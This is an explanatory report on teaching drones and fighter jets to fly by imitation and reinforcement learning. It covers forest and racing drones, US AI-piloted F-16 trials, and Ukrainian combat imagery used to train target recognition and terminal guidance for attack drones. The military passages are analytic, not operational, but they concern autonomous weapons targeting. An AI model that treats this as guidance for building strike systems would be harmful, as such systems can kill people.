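A small drone flying close to the ground has to work out from its camera where it can go. Researchers have trained drones to do this by copying pilots, hikers and planning programs, and some of these drones have flown well in places that weren't in their training data. How well a drone flies in a new place depends heavily on how that place differs from where it was trained. For example, trees in new positions are much easier for a drone trained in the woods than a brick patio is.

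### Flying between trees with DAgger

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, took DAgger from video games to a real forest. Their 420-gram quadrotor kept a constant height and forward speed, so the policy only had to choose how fast to move left or right. It was a linear formula,

ŷ = wᵀx

where ŷ is the sideways speed, x is a list of measurements and w holds their weights. Most of the measurements described edges, texture and apparent motion in different parts of the camera image. The rest included the drone's sideways drift and its recent commands.

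The pilot avoided trees early, so the first recordings contained no hard turns close to a trunk, and these had to come from later rounds of DAgger. In those rounds the pilot's joystick had no effect on the drone, and without that feedback the pilot often turned too far. The team fixed this by drawing a line on the video to show roughly where each command would lead, and by replaying the flights at a third of normal speed while the pilot labeled them.

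These are the results after three rounds in each place:

| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | One per 12 by 12 metres | One per 3 by 3 metres |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Further test flights | 800 m | 400 m |
| Policy's average distance per failure | About 50 m | About 40 m |
| Pilot's distance | Over 220 m without hitting a tree | About 80 m per failure |

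Ross and colleagues report that the drone avoided more than 680 trees over 3.4 kilometres, but it flew 2.2 kilometres of that during training. The drone also passed many of the trees without having to turn much. In the park, it made a strong turn for 41% of the trees, compared with 54% for the pilot.

Branches and leaves caused about 32% of the failures in the park. The pilot also had trouble seeing them in the video, so more labels from the same pilot might not have helped. Another 29% happened because the camera's view was too narrow. The drone would turn to avoid one tree, see another, turn back and hit the first tree sideways. The policy had no memory of the earlier images that showed the first tree.

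The team also tried the park policy in a separate, slightly denser area. The drone flew more than 100 metres without crashing, until it reached the limit of its radio link. The result is encouraging, but the test was short and the trees were similar.

### Recordings from hikers, cars and bicycles

A drone can learn from demonstrators who don't fly. Giusti and colleagues (2016) trained a quadrotor to follow a forest trail using images from a hiker's cameras. They labelled each image with the direction in which the hiker walked, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues. In *DroNet: Learning to Fly by Driving* (2018), Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues trained a drone on recordings from cars and bicycles.

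Collecting data from hikers and cyclists is cheap and safe, because a hiker can film a trail for hours without risking a drone crash. It works only if the policy copies something that both the demonstrator and the drone can do, such as choosing a direction. A cyclist can't demonstrate how to fly over a fence or respond to a gust, so the drone needs another source for those skills.

### Learning from a planner that knows the map

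A planning program can also give the demonstrations. The privileged-expert method works like this:

1. A simulator creates an obstacle course. A planner that knows the position of every obstacle finds a good path through it.
2. The simulator calculates what the drone's own camera would have recorded along the way.
3. A network learns to predict the planner's path from the camera data, without the map.
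4. Engineers put the network on a real drone and leave the planner behind.

In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio and colleagues (2021) used this method to train a quadrotor entirely in simulation. Their planner had a complete three-dimensional map and the drone's exact position and speed, and it could take as long as it needed to compute each path. The network had to be small enough to run on the drone at high speed.

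The drone had no training in real places, and its training courses contained only simplified trees and basic shapes such as cylinders and cubes. It still flew at 10 metres a second through dense forests, snow-covered terrain, derailed trains and collapsed buildings, according to *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023), a short account of the same work.

The drone could do this largely because its network received depth images, which show how far away things are, instead of photographs. A real trunk and a simulated cylinder look very different in a photograph but have nearly the same shape in a depth image. The team also added realistic sensor errors to the simulated images. Images from a new forest therefore resembled the training images much more closely than photographs would have.

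The method's main weakness is that the planner may act on information the camera doesn't have. If s is the full situation and o is the part of it that the camera records, a network trained with squared error learns

π(o) = E[π*(s) | o]

which is the average of the planner's answers over all the situations that look the same to the camera. If a wall hides a gap that is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the network learns to fly at the wall, just as averaging the drivers' swerves would send a car into the fallen mattress. The planner that trained Aero-VPA caused a similar problem when it headed in directions the drone's camera couldn't see.

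### Liquid neural networks

Depth images are less useful when a drone has to recognise a particular object, such as a red chair among other chairs. Chahine, Hasani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether drones could learn to do this from a human pilot and then do it somewhere that looked completely different (*Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, 2023). They compared six kinds of network, two of them "liquid".

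A liquid network's units change at a speed that depends on what the camera is seeing. In simplified form, each unit follows

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A

where x is the unit's state, I is the input, τ and A are constants, and f is a function whose weights are set in training. The part in brackets determines how quickly the unit responds. If τ is one second and f is 0, the unit moves 63% of the way to its new level in one second. If f is 4, it takes only a fifth of a second. One of the liquid networks, called NCP, solves this equation step by step. The other, CfC, uses a formula that approximates the solution and is faster to compute.

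MIT EECS's announcement, *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, describes networks that can "continuously adapt to new data inputs". Only the network's short-term state changes during flight. Its weights stay fixed, so the drone does not learn as it explores a new place, though the quoted phrase could give that impression.

Chahine and colleagues collected their training data from "a few runs" in the woods, in which a pilot flew between five targets. They cut these runs into separate approaches, then made artificial approaches by repeatedly cropping a single photograph so that the target seemed to move to the centre and grow. A program calculated the matching commands. For example, a target 50 pixels from the centre produced a turning command of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. The artificial approaches made the training set more than 2.5 times as large.

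In each test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair that was already in view. It had to come within 2 metres and keep the chair centred for 10 seconds. Each network made 40 flights in each place:

| Network | Training woods | Nearby woods | Lawn with buildings | Brick patio with other chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
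| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LSTM (long short-term memory) is a long-established network for processing sequences. In the nearby woods it did about as well as the liquid networks, but on the patio it succeeded in 11 flights, while CfC, one of the liquid networks, succeeded in 27. That difference is too large to be explained by luck in individual flights. CfC also reached the chair in nine of ten flights from 20 metres, twice the usual training distance, while LSTM failed all ten.

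The results don't support the paper's broader claim that both forms of liquid network, and no other networks, are this robust. On the lawn, NCP, one of the liquid forms, succeeded slightly less often than LSTM, which isn't a liquid network. The team also appears to have tested only one trained network of each kind. Forty flights are enough to measure that network well, but training the same design again could produce a better or worse one.

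The changes of season are also a weaker test than they sound, because the training images already included summer, autumn and winter. The lawn and patio were new scenes, however, since neither appeared in the training data.

### Did the network learn the cause of the task?

Chahine and colleagues say CfC succeeded because liquid networks capture cause and effect. In this task, that would mean steering by the chair's position and ignoring scenery that happened to appear with it. They give a mathematical argument and several kinds of experimental evidence.

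The mathematical argument is that a liquid network counts as a "dynamic causal model" if f always increases, stays within limits and never changes too abruptly. But these conditions concern the form of the equation, so even an untrained network could meet them. They can't show that a trained network steers by the chair instead of, say, a patch of sunlight.

The researchers also mapped which parts of each image the networks' early layers responded to most. The liquid networks' maps were more concentrated on the chair. However, in some flights the LSTM's map also highlighted the chair and the drone still flew elsewhere, so a map that highlights the chair doesn't prove that the network is using the chair to steer.

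In the artificial approaches, the target's position determined every turning command, so they probably taught all six networks part of the right relationship between the two. Someone or something had to find the target in each photograph to make these examples, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the networks learned "without any guidance" about the object. The artificial approaches can't explain why CfC did better than LSTM, though, because both trained on the same kind of data.

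The most convincing evidence comes from tests that changed the target or its surroundings. When the researchers turned the chair by 90 degrees on the lawn, CfC's success rate fell by only about 10%, while LSTM's halved. When they covered half of the chair, CfC's success rate fell by about 30% and NCP's did not fall. CfC also chose the correct chair on the patio in about two-thirds of its flights, even with other red chairs nearby.

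So CfC probably relied more on the chair and less on the background than the other networks did. This doesn't show that the network understood the task. A more direct test would be to paste the same chair into many backgrounds, then remove it, and measure how the network's commands change.

*Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, a later study by some of the same researchers, gives another reason for caution. Quach, Chahine and colleagues trained liquid networks only on flights in a photorealistic simulation of a room. The best network reached its first target in 96% of simulated runs and succeeded in 75% of 40 real flights. Another version, trained on images at three frames a second, succeeded in 85% of real flights to a target of one colour but only 25% to a target of the other. Performance also depended on the frame rate of the training data,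 a problem that *LNN-Fly* (2026) addresses for drones avoiding obstacles.

### PILOT

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *PILOT*, returned to the privileged-expert method and gave the policy a short memory. Their planner is given every obstacle's position and produces paths meant to stay at least 75 centimetres away. The policy receives the last ten depth images, the drone's velocity at the time of each image, and the direction of the goal. It outputs points that define a smooth path, because the researchers consider systems that output one command at a time, such as DroNet, less reliable in new scenes.

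Training also penalises paths that exceed the drone's limits or pass too close to an obstacle. The simulator can check for both because it has the full map, as in ChauffeurNet's training. The real drone has no such check, and according to the paper, the penalties don't guarantee safety.

The team ran 100 simulated flights of about 20 metres in each of six new courses. It compared PILOT with a version that received only the latest image, with EGO-Planner, a conventional planning program, and with NavRL, a policy trained by reinforcement learning:

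| Course | PILOT | PILOT with one image | EGO-Planner | NavRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse cylinders | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Moderate cylinders | 100% | 93% | 79% | 95% |
| Dense cylinders | 96% | 82% | 78% | 63% |
| Tilted cylinders | 91% | 83% | 74% | 95% |
| Cubes | 97% | 93% | 88% | 97% |
| Narrow gates | 83% | 0% | 100% | 81% |

Memory made the biggest difference at the gates, which were 1.3 metres wide. A drone passing through a gate can no longer see the frame beside it, just as the quadrotor couldn't see the trees it hit. But when the drone's memory held 15 images instead of ten, success on the dense course fell from 96% to 89%. The researchers think the longer history made training harder. It may also have given the policy more past velocities to copy, as happened with Aero-VPA.

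EGO-Planner's perfect score at the gates shows that a learned policy isn't always the best choice. PILOT's main practical advantage over the planner it learned from is speed. It plans a path in about 9 milliseconds, while its teacher takes about 54 and needs a map.

PILOT then flew a real quadrotor in three unfamiliar places without further training. The drone crossed a room with boxes and doorways to a goal 6.5 metres away, flew about 15 metres through a wood, and avoided pillars outdoors. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, so these flights show that the transfer can work but not how often. The team has left moving obstacles and disturbances such as wind for future work.

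### Three or four demonstrations

Adang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Behavior Cloning*, needed far less data for a drone flying through two gates. Their method keeps the recordings and looks things up in them during the flight. It finds stretches of recording that resemble the last two seconds, then looks for weights g that solve

Hg ≈ z, with the weights adding up to 1

where z is the drone's recent history and the columns of H are the similar histories. The same weights then combine the actions that followed in the recordings, and a small fitted correction adjusts the result.

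Suppose one recording shows the drone 20 centimetres left of a gate's centre and tilting 3 degrees to the right, and another shows it 10 centimetres right and tilting 1.5 degrees to the left. If the drone is now 5 centimetres left, weighting each recording by 0.5 reproduces its position and gives a tilt of 0.75 degrees to the right. Weights can be negative, so the method can go slightly beyond the recorded positions.

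The drone completed a simple loop in all ten attempts after training on three demonstrations of about 25 seconds each. It completed a figure-eight in eight of ten attempts after training on four demonstrations of about 34 seconds. Both failures happened because different parts of the route looked alike. In one, the drone repeated a section it had already flown, and in the other, it finished by flying through the lower gate instead of the upper one.

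More demonstrations of the same route might not fix this, because the two views would still look alike. The drone needs to know how far through the task it is. In a separate test, a robot arm had to move a bag from one plate to the other. When the bag was halfway across, the camera image didn't show which plate it had come from. The new method used its recent history and succeeded in 34 of 40 attempts, while a large pretrained model without memory succeeded in eight.

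The drone flew through the same gates as in the demonstrations and stayed about 10 centimetres from the nearest recorded path on average. This is good evidence that a few recordings can teach a fixed route, but the experiment didn't test the drone in an unfamiliar place. Adang and colleagues warn that a drone that strays far from the demonstrations may need recovery actions that nobody recorded.

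### Comparing the results

The experiments differ so much that their success rates can't be ranked directly:

| Study | Source of demonstrations | What the policy copied | Test place compared with training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Human pilot | Sideways speed | Similar trees in another area | Over 100 m without a crash |
| Loquercio and colleagues | Planner with a full map | Path | Real forests and ruins instead of simulated shapes | Flights at 10 m/s |
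| Chahine and colleagues, CfC | Human pilot | Velocity commands | Patio instead of woods | 27 of 40 flights |
| Zhang and colleagues, PILOT | Planner with a full map | Path | Real room, wood and pillars instead of simulation | Reached the goals, attempts not counted |
| Adang and colleagues | Three or four recorded flights | Next action | Same gates | 18 of 20 flights |

The length of the flights also matters. If a drone is equally likely to fail on every metre, its chance of completing a flight of length d is

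P = e^(−d/m)

where m is the average distance between failures. In the dense forest, Ross and colleagues' drone averaged 40 metres between failures, which gives it a 59% chance of completing 21 metres. PILOT completed 96% of its simulated flights of that length among even denser obstacles, so its m is about 510 metres. This is a large improvement, even allowing for the difference between a simulator and a real forest. But at the same failure rate, PILOT would complete a one-kilometre flight only about one time in seven.

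## Why do many combat and racing aircraft learn by trial and error instead?

The drones in the last section learned from pilots and planning programs that could already do the task well. Racing teams and air forces want aircraft that fly at the machine's limits, where demonstrations are scarce and may not be good enough to copy, so many researchers use reinforcement learning in a simulator instead. The clearest evidence comes from drone racing, because the teams publish their methods and race human champions on the same track. The US military has let learned policies fly fighter jets since December 2022 but has disclosed much less about how it trained them.

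### Why trial and error suits these tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a program can calculate, which is easy to write for a race. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe a racing drone built around a policy from Delft University of Technology. The main part of its reward at step k was

r_k = λ min(d_{k−1} − d_k, v_max Δt)

where d_k is the distance to the centre of the next gate, Δt is the length of a step and λ is a weight. A drone flying straight at a gate at 28 metres a second gets 28 centimetres closer in a hundredth of a second. The term v_max limits the reward for speed. If it is 10 metres a second, the drone earns nothing extra for getting more than 10 centimetres closer in one step. The team used this limit to train slower, safer policies. A crash cost 10, which cancels ten metres of progress if λ is 1.

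Even a simple goal can leave out a requirement. An early policy kept switching the motors between minimum and maximum until they overheated, so the team added a penalty for abrupt changes.

Trial and error also needs a good simulator, which is easier to build for a racing drone than for a car. A quadrotor's motion follows from equations for thrust, drag and rotation, and the Delft team estimated the constants in those equations from fast flights. If the drone races alone, the simulator doesn't have to model pedestrians or other drivers reacting to it.

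Recordings of human flying are scarce for the conditions that matter most. Few people can fly a fighter at its limits, as the attempts to clone fighter pilots' skills showed, and researchers can't ask those pilots to dodge a real missile for a recording.

Copying also limits how well the policy can do. If the pilot takes 19 seconds to fly a course, a perfect clone also takes 19 seconds, and the cloning loss penalises any faster route. Stanford's helicopters flew better than their pilot by following the path he had intended to fly, but they still depended on him to choose a good manoeuvre.

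### Swift

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. Its policy learned in simulation, with rewards for getting closer to the next gate and keeping it in view. The team then flew the real drone while a motion-capture system measured its exact position, which showed how the drone's movement and position estimates differed from the simulator's. They added those differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. Swift therefore did learn from recorded flights, but about the drone and its sensors rather than a pilot's technique.

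Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions, who had practised on the track for a week. It lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate, and only two by being slower. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time.

In the split-S, a dive through one gate and back through another beneath it, the human pilots were faster at the start and end, but Swift turned more tightly and was faster overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift had learned to plan further ahead than human pilots, who plan only about one gate ahead. A policy cloned from these pilots would probably have copied their wider turn.

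Some of Swift's advantage was unrelated to how it learned. It responded in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, and its sensors measured accelerations that a pilot on the ground can't feel. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

### MonoRace

MAVLab, the Delft team's own lab, points out that Swift raced in a laboratory where Swift's researchers controlled the conditions, the hardware and the track. MonoRace competed in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, using a drone and a track that the organisers supplied. *Science Robotics* published the study in October 2026.

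| | Swift | MonoRace |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors on the drone | Stereo camera, gate camera and inertial unit | One camera and an inertial unit |
| External position tracking | Used to improve the simulator, but not in races | None |
| Course | Three laps, seven gates each | Two laps, 11 gates each |
| What the policy controls | Total thrust and rotation rates | Each motor directly |
| Top speed | About 22 m/s | 28 m/s |

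A vision program finds the gates in MonoRace's camera images and estimates the drone's position. The policy, a network small enough to run on the flight controller, then sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. During training, the team randomly varied the simulated drone's properties, most of them by 40% or more, to narrow the gap between simulation and reality.

MonoRace's fastest run took 16.59 seconds by the organisers' clock, about 13% less time than the best human run in the knockout tournament, which took 19.14 seconds. The drone also won all three of its heats against former world champions. Those wins are weaker evidence of its speed than the times are, because none of its opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and in the final MonoRace didn't record one either.

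The faster policies were less reliable. The policy that won the time trial for autonomous drones completed five of its seven flights, while a slower policy, which took about 23 seconds, completed 88% of 43 flights. The faster policy's two crashes happened because hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit. The team fixed this by using the drone's flight model to estimate acceleration whenever the sensor's reading looked wrong. The simulator predicted completion times well but crash rates poorly, because it didn't accurately reproduce errors in the vision system. This is a serious limitation for dangerous missions, where crash rates matter more than lap times.

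The drone also knew the course in advance. Bahnam and colleagues describe using the gates' known positions to work out where the drone was, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that it had no preloaded map. The vision program relies on the gates' rectangular shape. The drone couldn't detect other drones, and in a race with four drones it flew into a competitor. Flying through an unfamiliar building with other aircraft in it would be a very different task.

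In January 2026 the world champion MinChan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing, another autonomous team, in a best-of-nine final organised by A2RL, the Abu Dhabi racing league. According to DroneDJ, they had won four races each when the drone clipped a gate in the last one and failed to recover. One race is too small a margin to show which was better, and A2RL's announcement of the result doesn't describe how TII Racing trained its drone. Swift was also weak at recovering from collisions. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it wasn't trained to do so, whereas human pilots can crash at full speed and continue if the drone still works.

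### The US fighter trials

The American trials began in simulation. In 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which a program beat a human pilot in a series of simulated fights. That work led to live flights, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The table shows how much of each later trial was real:

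| Trial | Real | Simulated or simplified | Training disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfights, 2023 | Two jets and a human opponent | Combat, with data shared between the jets | "Machine learning" |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | The jet and its manoeuvres | The missile | Randomised simulation |
| Have Heat, April 2026 | The jet, infrared sensor and piloted target | Ended at an intercept position | No specific method |
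| VENOM, announced July 2026 | A converted standard F-16 | No opponent reported | None |

The first three trials used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified for research. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes against a crewed F-16. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI but never had to.

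These flights showed that a learned policy could control a fighter close to another aircraft, but not that it could win a real fight. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory disclosed who won, according to The Washington Times (2024). The two jets also exchanged data throughout, as TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* reports, and an enemy wouldn't share its data.

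Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (February 2026) revealed Have Remy, a project that tested missile evasion. The company and students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School trained dozens of policies on billions of simulated missions. The simulations were simplified and, like MonoRace's, randomised. The best policies moved on to more accurate simulators, and at least five flew on the X-62A. Lockheed Martin doesn't name the algorithm, though practice on this scale is typical of reinforcement learning.

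On about half a dozen live flights, a two-person crew took off, chose a policy and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The policy flew until it dodged the simulated missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. Aerospace America reports that the policy mostly used familiar manoeuvres. In one exception, it went left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A policy trained to copy fighter pilots would be unlikely to do this, because pilots normally bank left and pull back on the stick.

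An unusual manoeuvre isn't necessarily a better one. The participants stressed that they were testing whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to the real jet, and they agreed that it did. Some of the missiles were impossible to avoid, and the trials didn't measure how often a jet flown by the policies would survive a real missile, which might behave differently from the simulated one.

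Have Heat replaced simulated target data with a real sensor. In April 2026 the X-62A used an infrared pod to track a T-38 training jet, and a policy flew the X-62A into position to intercept it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, and AIN's *USAF Demonstrates AI Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026) adds that the T-38 had a pilot. This is an advance on the dogfights because an infrared sensor can track an aircraft that isn't sharing its position. But the 27 intercepts are difficult to interpret because Lockheed Martin doesn't say how many attempts failed or how hard the T-38's pilot tried to get away.

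In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI policy was flying an F-16 from the VENOM programme. The Air Force has modified six standard F-16s for VENOM, so it will no longer be limited to testing policies on a single unusual research jet. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. The jets will next test several policies in DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which focuses on combat beyond visual range. Despite the word "Reinforcements" in the programme's name, its policies don't necessarily use reinforcement learning.

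Pilots were ready to take over in the dogfights, Have Remy and the VENOM flights, so it is hard to judge how the policies would perform alone. Of these trials, only the dogfights are known to have included a human opponent who fought back, and nobody fired a real weapon at the AI-controlled jet in any of them.

### Where human recordings still help

A policy that learns without demonstrations may take a very long time to find a useful sequence of actions. Demonstrations can give it a starting point. Sever and colleagues, for example, used reinforcement learning to correct F-16 manoeuvres that had first been cloned from demonstrations. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, tested a way to use imitation and reinforcement learning together. Their simulated aircraft had to chase an opponent, keep the opponent within 15 degrees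 of its own direction of flight for five seconds, and hit it with its only missile.

The demonstrations were 20 successful fights by the simulator's rule-based pilot, about 30,000 rows in all. Training minimised

(1 − λ) L_RL + αλ L_BC

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, L_BC is the cloning loss and α balances their sizes. In the better of two versions, a separate network estimated how much reward each action would lead to. If it rated the action of a clone of the expert above the policy's own, λ was 1 and the policy copied the expert. Otherwise λ was 0 and the policy followed the reward. These are the shares of fights in which the missile hit, averaged over the best results from four training runs:

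| Training | Opponent flying straight | Weaving | Circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 100% | 73% | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning (TD3) | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning (SAC) | 99% | 98.5% | 76% |
| Combined method | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Rule-based expert | 100% | 100% | 100% |

TD3 and SAC are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and the combined method builds on TD3. On its own, TD3 learned to chase and aim but usually fired too early. The demonstrations showed when to fire, which is hard to discover by chance with only one missile per fight. But they weren't essential. SAC learned to fire without them and did nearly as well as the combined method against two of the three opponents.

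Li and colleagues' policy earned more reward than the expert against the straight and weaving opponents, but it never hit more often, and it did slightly worse on both measures against the circling opponent. These results only partly support their claim that the policy outperformed the expert. The opponents followed fixed patterns and never fired back. The reward had no penalty for losing the aircraft, and some policies learned to ram the opponent even though ramming earned no bonus. The study shows that demonstrations can speed up learning in a simple fight, but it used no recordings of human pilots.

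Engineers also supply human knowledge through flight-safety rules, which they can often write directly. In the 2023 dogfights, the AI followed all the training rules for human pilots, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a programme, run alongside Have Heat, that tested software meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. Recordings would be more useful for conventions that nobody has written down, such as how a pilot expects a neighbouring aircraft to begin a turn. An aircraft that banks right to go left might confuse a missile, but it could also surprise a friendly pilot alongside.

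Recordings could also make simulated opponents more realistic. A policy that trains only against scripted aircraft can learn tricks that work on the script, and one that trains against copies of itself may never face human tactics. Clones of human pilots would add some of those tactics. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning will steer the fight into situations missing from the clones' recordings if the clones are easiest to beat there. It could then win nearly every simulated fight by exploiting mistakes that a real pilot wouldn't make.

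## What do military drones and ground vehicles learn from recorded missions?

Military drones and ground vehicles mostly learn to recognise targets from recorded missions. Ukraine has millions of labelled images from combat, and in 2026 it opened them to foreign partners for training AI. But public descriptions of these images don't mention what the pilots did with their controls, which a program would need to copy their flying.

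### Ukraine's combat recordings

In March 2026 Ukraine's government approved a scheme that lets allied countries and companies train AI models on its battlefield data. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026) quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, as saying the data includes millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. An annotated frame is a still image in which someone has marked and named the objects.

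The platform, Avengers Labs, holds more than 5 million of these frames and sensor data covering millions of detected objects. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, the system in which Ukraine's forces combine reports and drone video into a shared map. In September 2026, Britain became the first foreign country with access, which is limited to a maximum of a dozen companies.

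Companies train their models inside a secure system and can't download the images. Access is free, but they must license the resulting software to Ukraine's army, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which summarises a New York Times report. More than 30 Ukrainian companies already train models there, and three of the resulting products are in use on the battlefield, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026).

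Another platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on ordinary and thermal images of drones and other aerial targets in different weather and at different times of day. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Opens AI Dataroom With Real Battlefield Data for Defense Companies* reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June 2026. One of their main aims is to build interceptors that can find and stop attack drones.

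Also in June, Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence would train AI on 500,000 hours of video from the war. That is slightly more than all the driving in Waymo's scaling study. At 30 frames a second, it would come to 54 billion frames, over 10,000 times as many as Avengers Labs has labelled. Labelling is much slower than filming because people have to mark every vehicle in a frame.

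### Are the pilots' controls in the data?

Accounts of Avengers Labs mention labelled frames, video, audio, text and sensor readings, but not stick positions or motor commands. Ukraine may still have such records, but these accounts give no reason to think that companies can use the platform to train software to imitate pilots.

Judging by the number of frames, the dataset is also probably a collection of selected images rather than complete flights. If 5 million frames came from 50,000 flights, each flight supplied an average of 100 frames, or about three seconds of video. Ukraine's defence ministry counts 5 million frames, which make only about 46 hours of continuous footage, although Fakti.bg's headline refers to 5 million videos.

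The archive also contains unedited recordings from reconnaissance and attack drones, according to 24tv.ua's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ*. A program could estimate a drone's path from the way the picture changes and train a policy to follow similar paths. But the program would have to guess why the drone moved, since a drift to the left could be the pilot's decision, a gust of wind or the pilot's correction of an earlier mistake.

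Even a complete log of the controls would be hard to use if the video reached the pilot late. Operators can face signal delays of two to three seconds, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 30 to 45 metres in that time. Engineers could shift the rows of the log to compensate, as Isaac and Sammut did for reaction time, but a changing radio delay is harder to correct.

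### What the recognisers can do

Avengers began in 2022 as a group of volunteers who analysed video for the military. According to CSIS, the team wrote labelling rules that cover image resolution and season, then recruited volunteers and companies to help with the labelling. The team tests its models on a separate set of images that includes difficult cases, such as a tank in bushes or under an anti-drone net. The team found that several small models, each trained for one type of camera or drone, were more accurate than one large model.

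The defence ministry claims that software trained on this data detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs*. The software processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. However, the 70% figure can be based only on targets that somebody eventually found, so a well-hidden gun that both the software and human analysts miss doesn't lower it.

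The 70% figure also leaves out false alarms. Fakti.bg reports that the head of one company put false signals at below 5% during training, which could mean two different things. Suppose a drone films 1,000 objects, ten of which are real targets, and the software finds seven of them. If 5% of the other 990 objects set off an alarm, there will be about 50 false alarms, and only one alarm in eight will be right. If 5% of all alarms are false, 19 in 20 will be right. The higher number of false alarms is manageable only if a person checks each alarm before the drone attacks.

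### Guidance after a person picks the target

Models trained on the Avengers data have two main uses, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Украинская "оборонка" получила 5 млн фото для тренировки ИИ*. The first is terminal guidance, in which an operator selects a target and the drone corrects its own path over the last part of the flight. In the second, the drone goes to a set area and identifies a target there by itself.

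Terminal guidance, which steers a drone over the last stretch to its target, can work without imitating a pilot. In the systems that CSIS describes, one program tracks the chosen object in the camera image while another controls the flight. The software that recognises objects can learn from labelled combat images, and engineers can write or tune the flight controller without recordings of pilots.

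The aim is to keep the drone on course when the operator loses contact. Jamming often blocks the radio link close to a valuable target, and hills or buildings can block it when a drone flies low. A drone that can complete the approach alone also avoids the signal delay that makes a moving vehicle particularly hard for a remote pilot to follow.

### Does success really rise from 10–20% to 70–80%?

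CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, mainly terminal guidance, raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures in interviews. They know the systems well, but some may also make or sell them, and CSIS gives no flight counts or controlled trial results.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on who was flying before. CSIS also reports that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time. The table shows how many times more successful a guided drone would be:

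| Success rate without guidance | If guidance achieves 70% | If guidance achieves 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 times | 8 times |
| 20% | 3.5 times | 4 times |
| 30% (skilled pilot, low end) | 2.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 50% (skilled pilot, high end) | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

CSIS's summary that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed" fits only the upper end of its 10–20% range. If guided drones succeed equally often no matter who launches them, the gain for the best pilots could be less than half as large.

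The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose soldiers launch 100 guided drones, 40 get far enough for the operator to select a target, and 30 of those hit it. The success rate is 75% if only the drones that began terminal guidance are counted, but 30% if every launch is. Jamming, bad weather and faulty parts can bring down a drone before the guidance starts. CSIS doesn't specify which flights the interviewees counted, and a comparison would be unfair if it counted manual drones from launch and guided ones from target selection.

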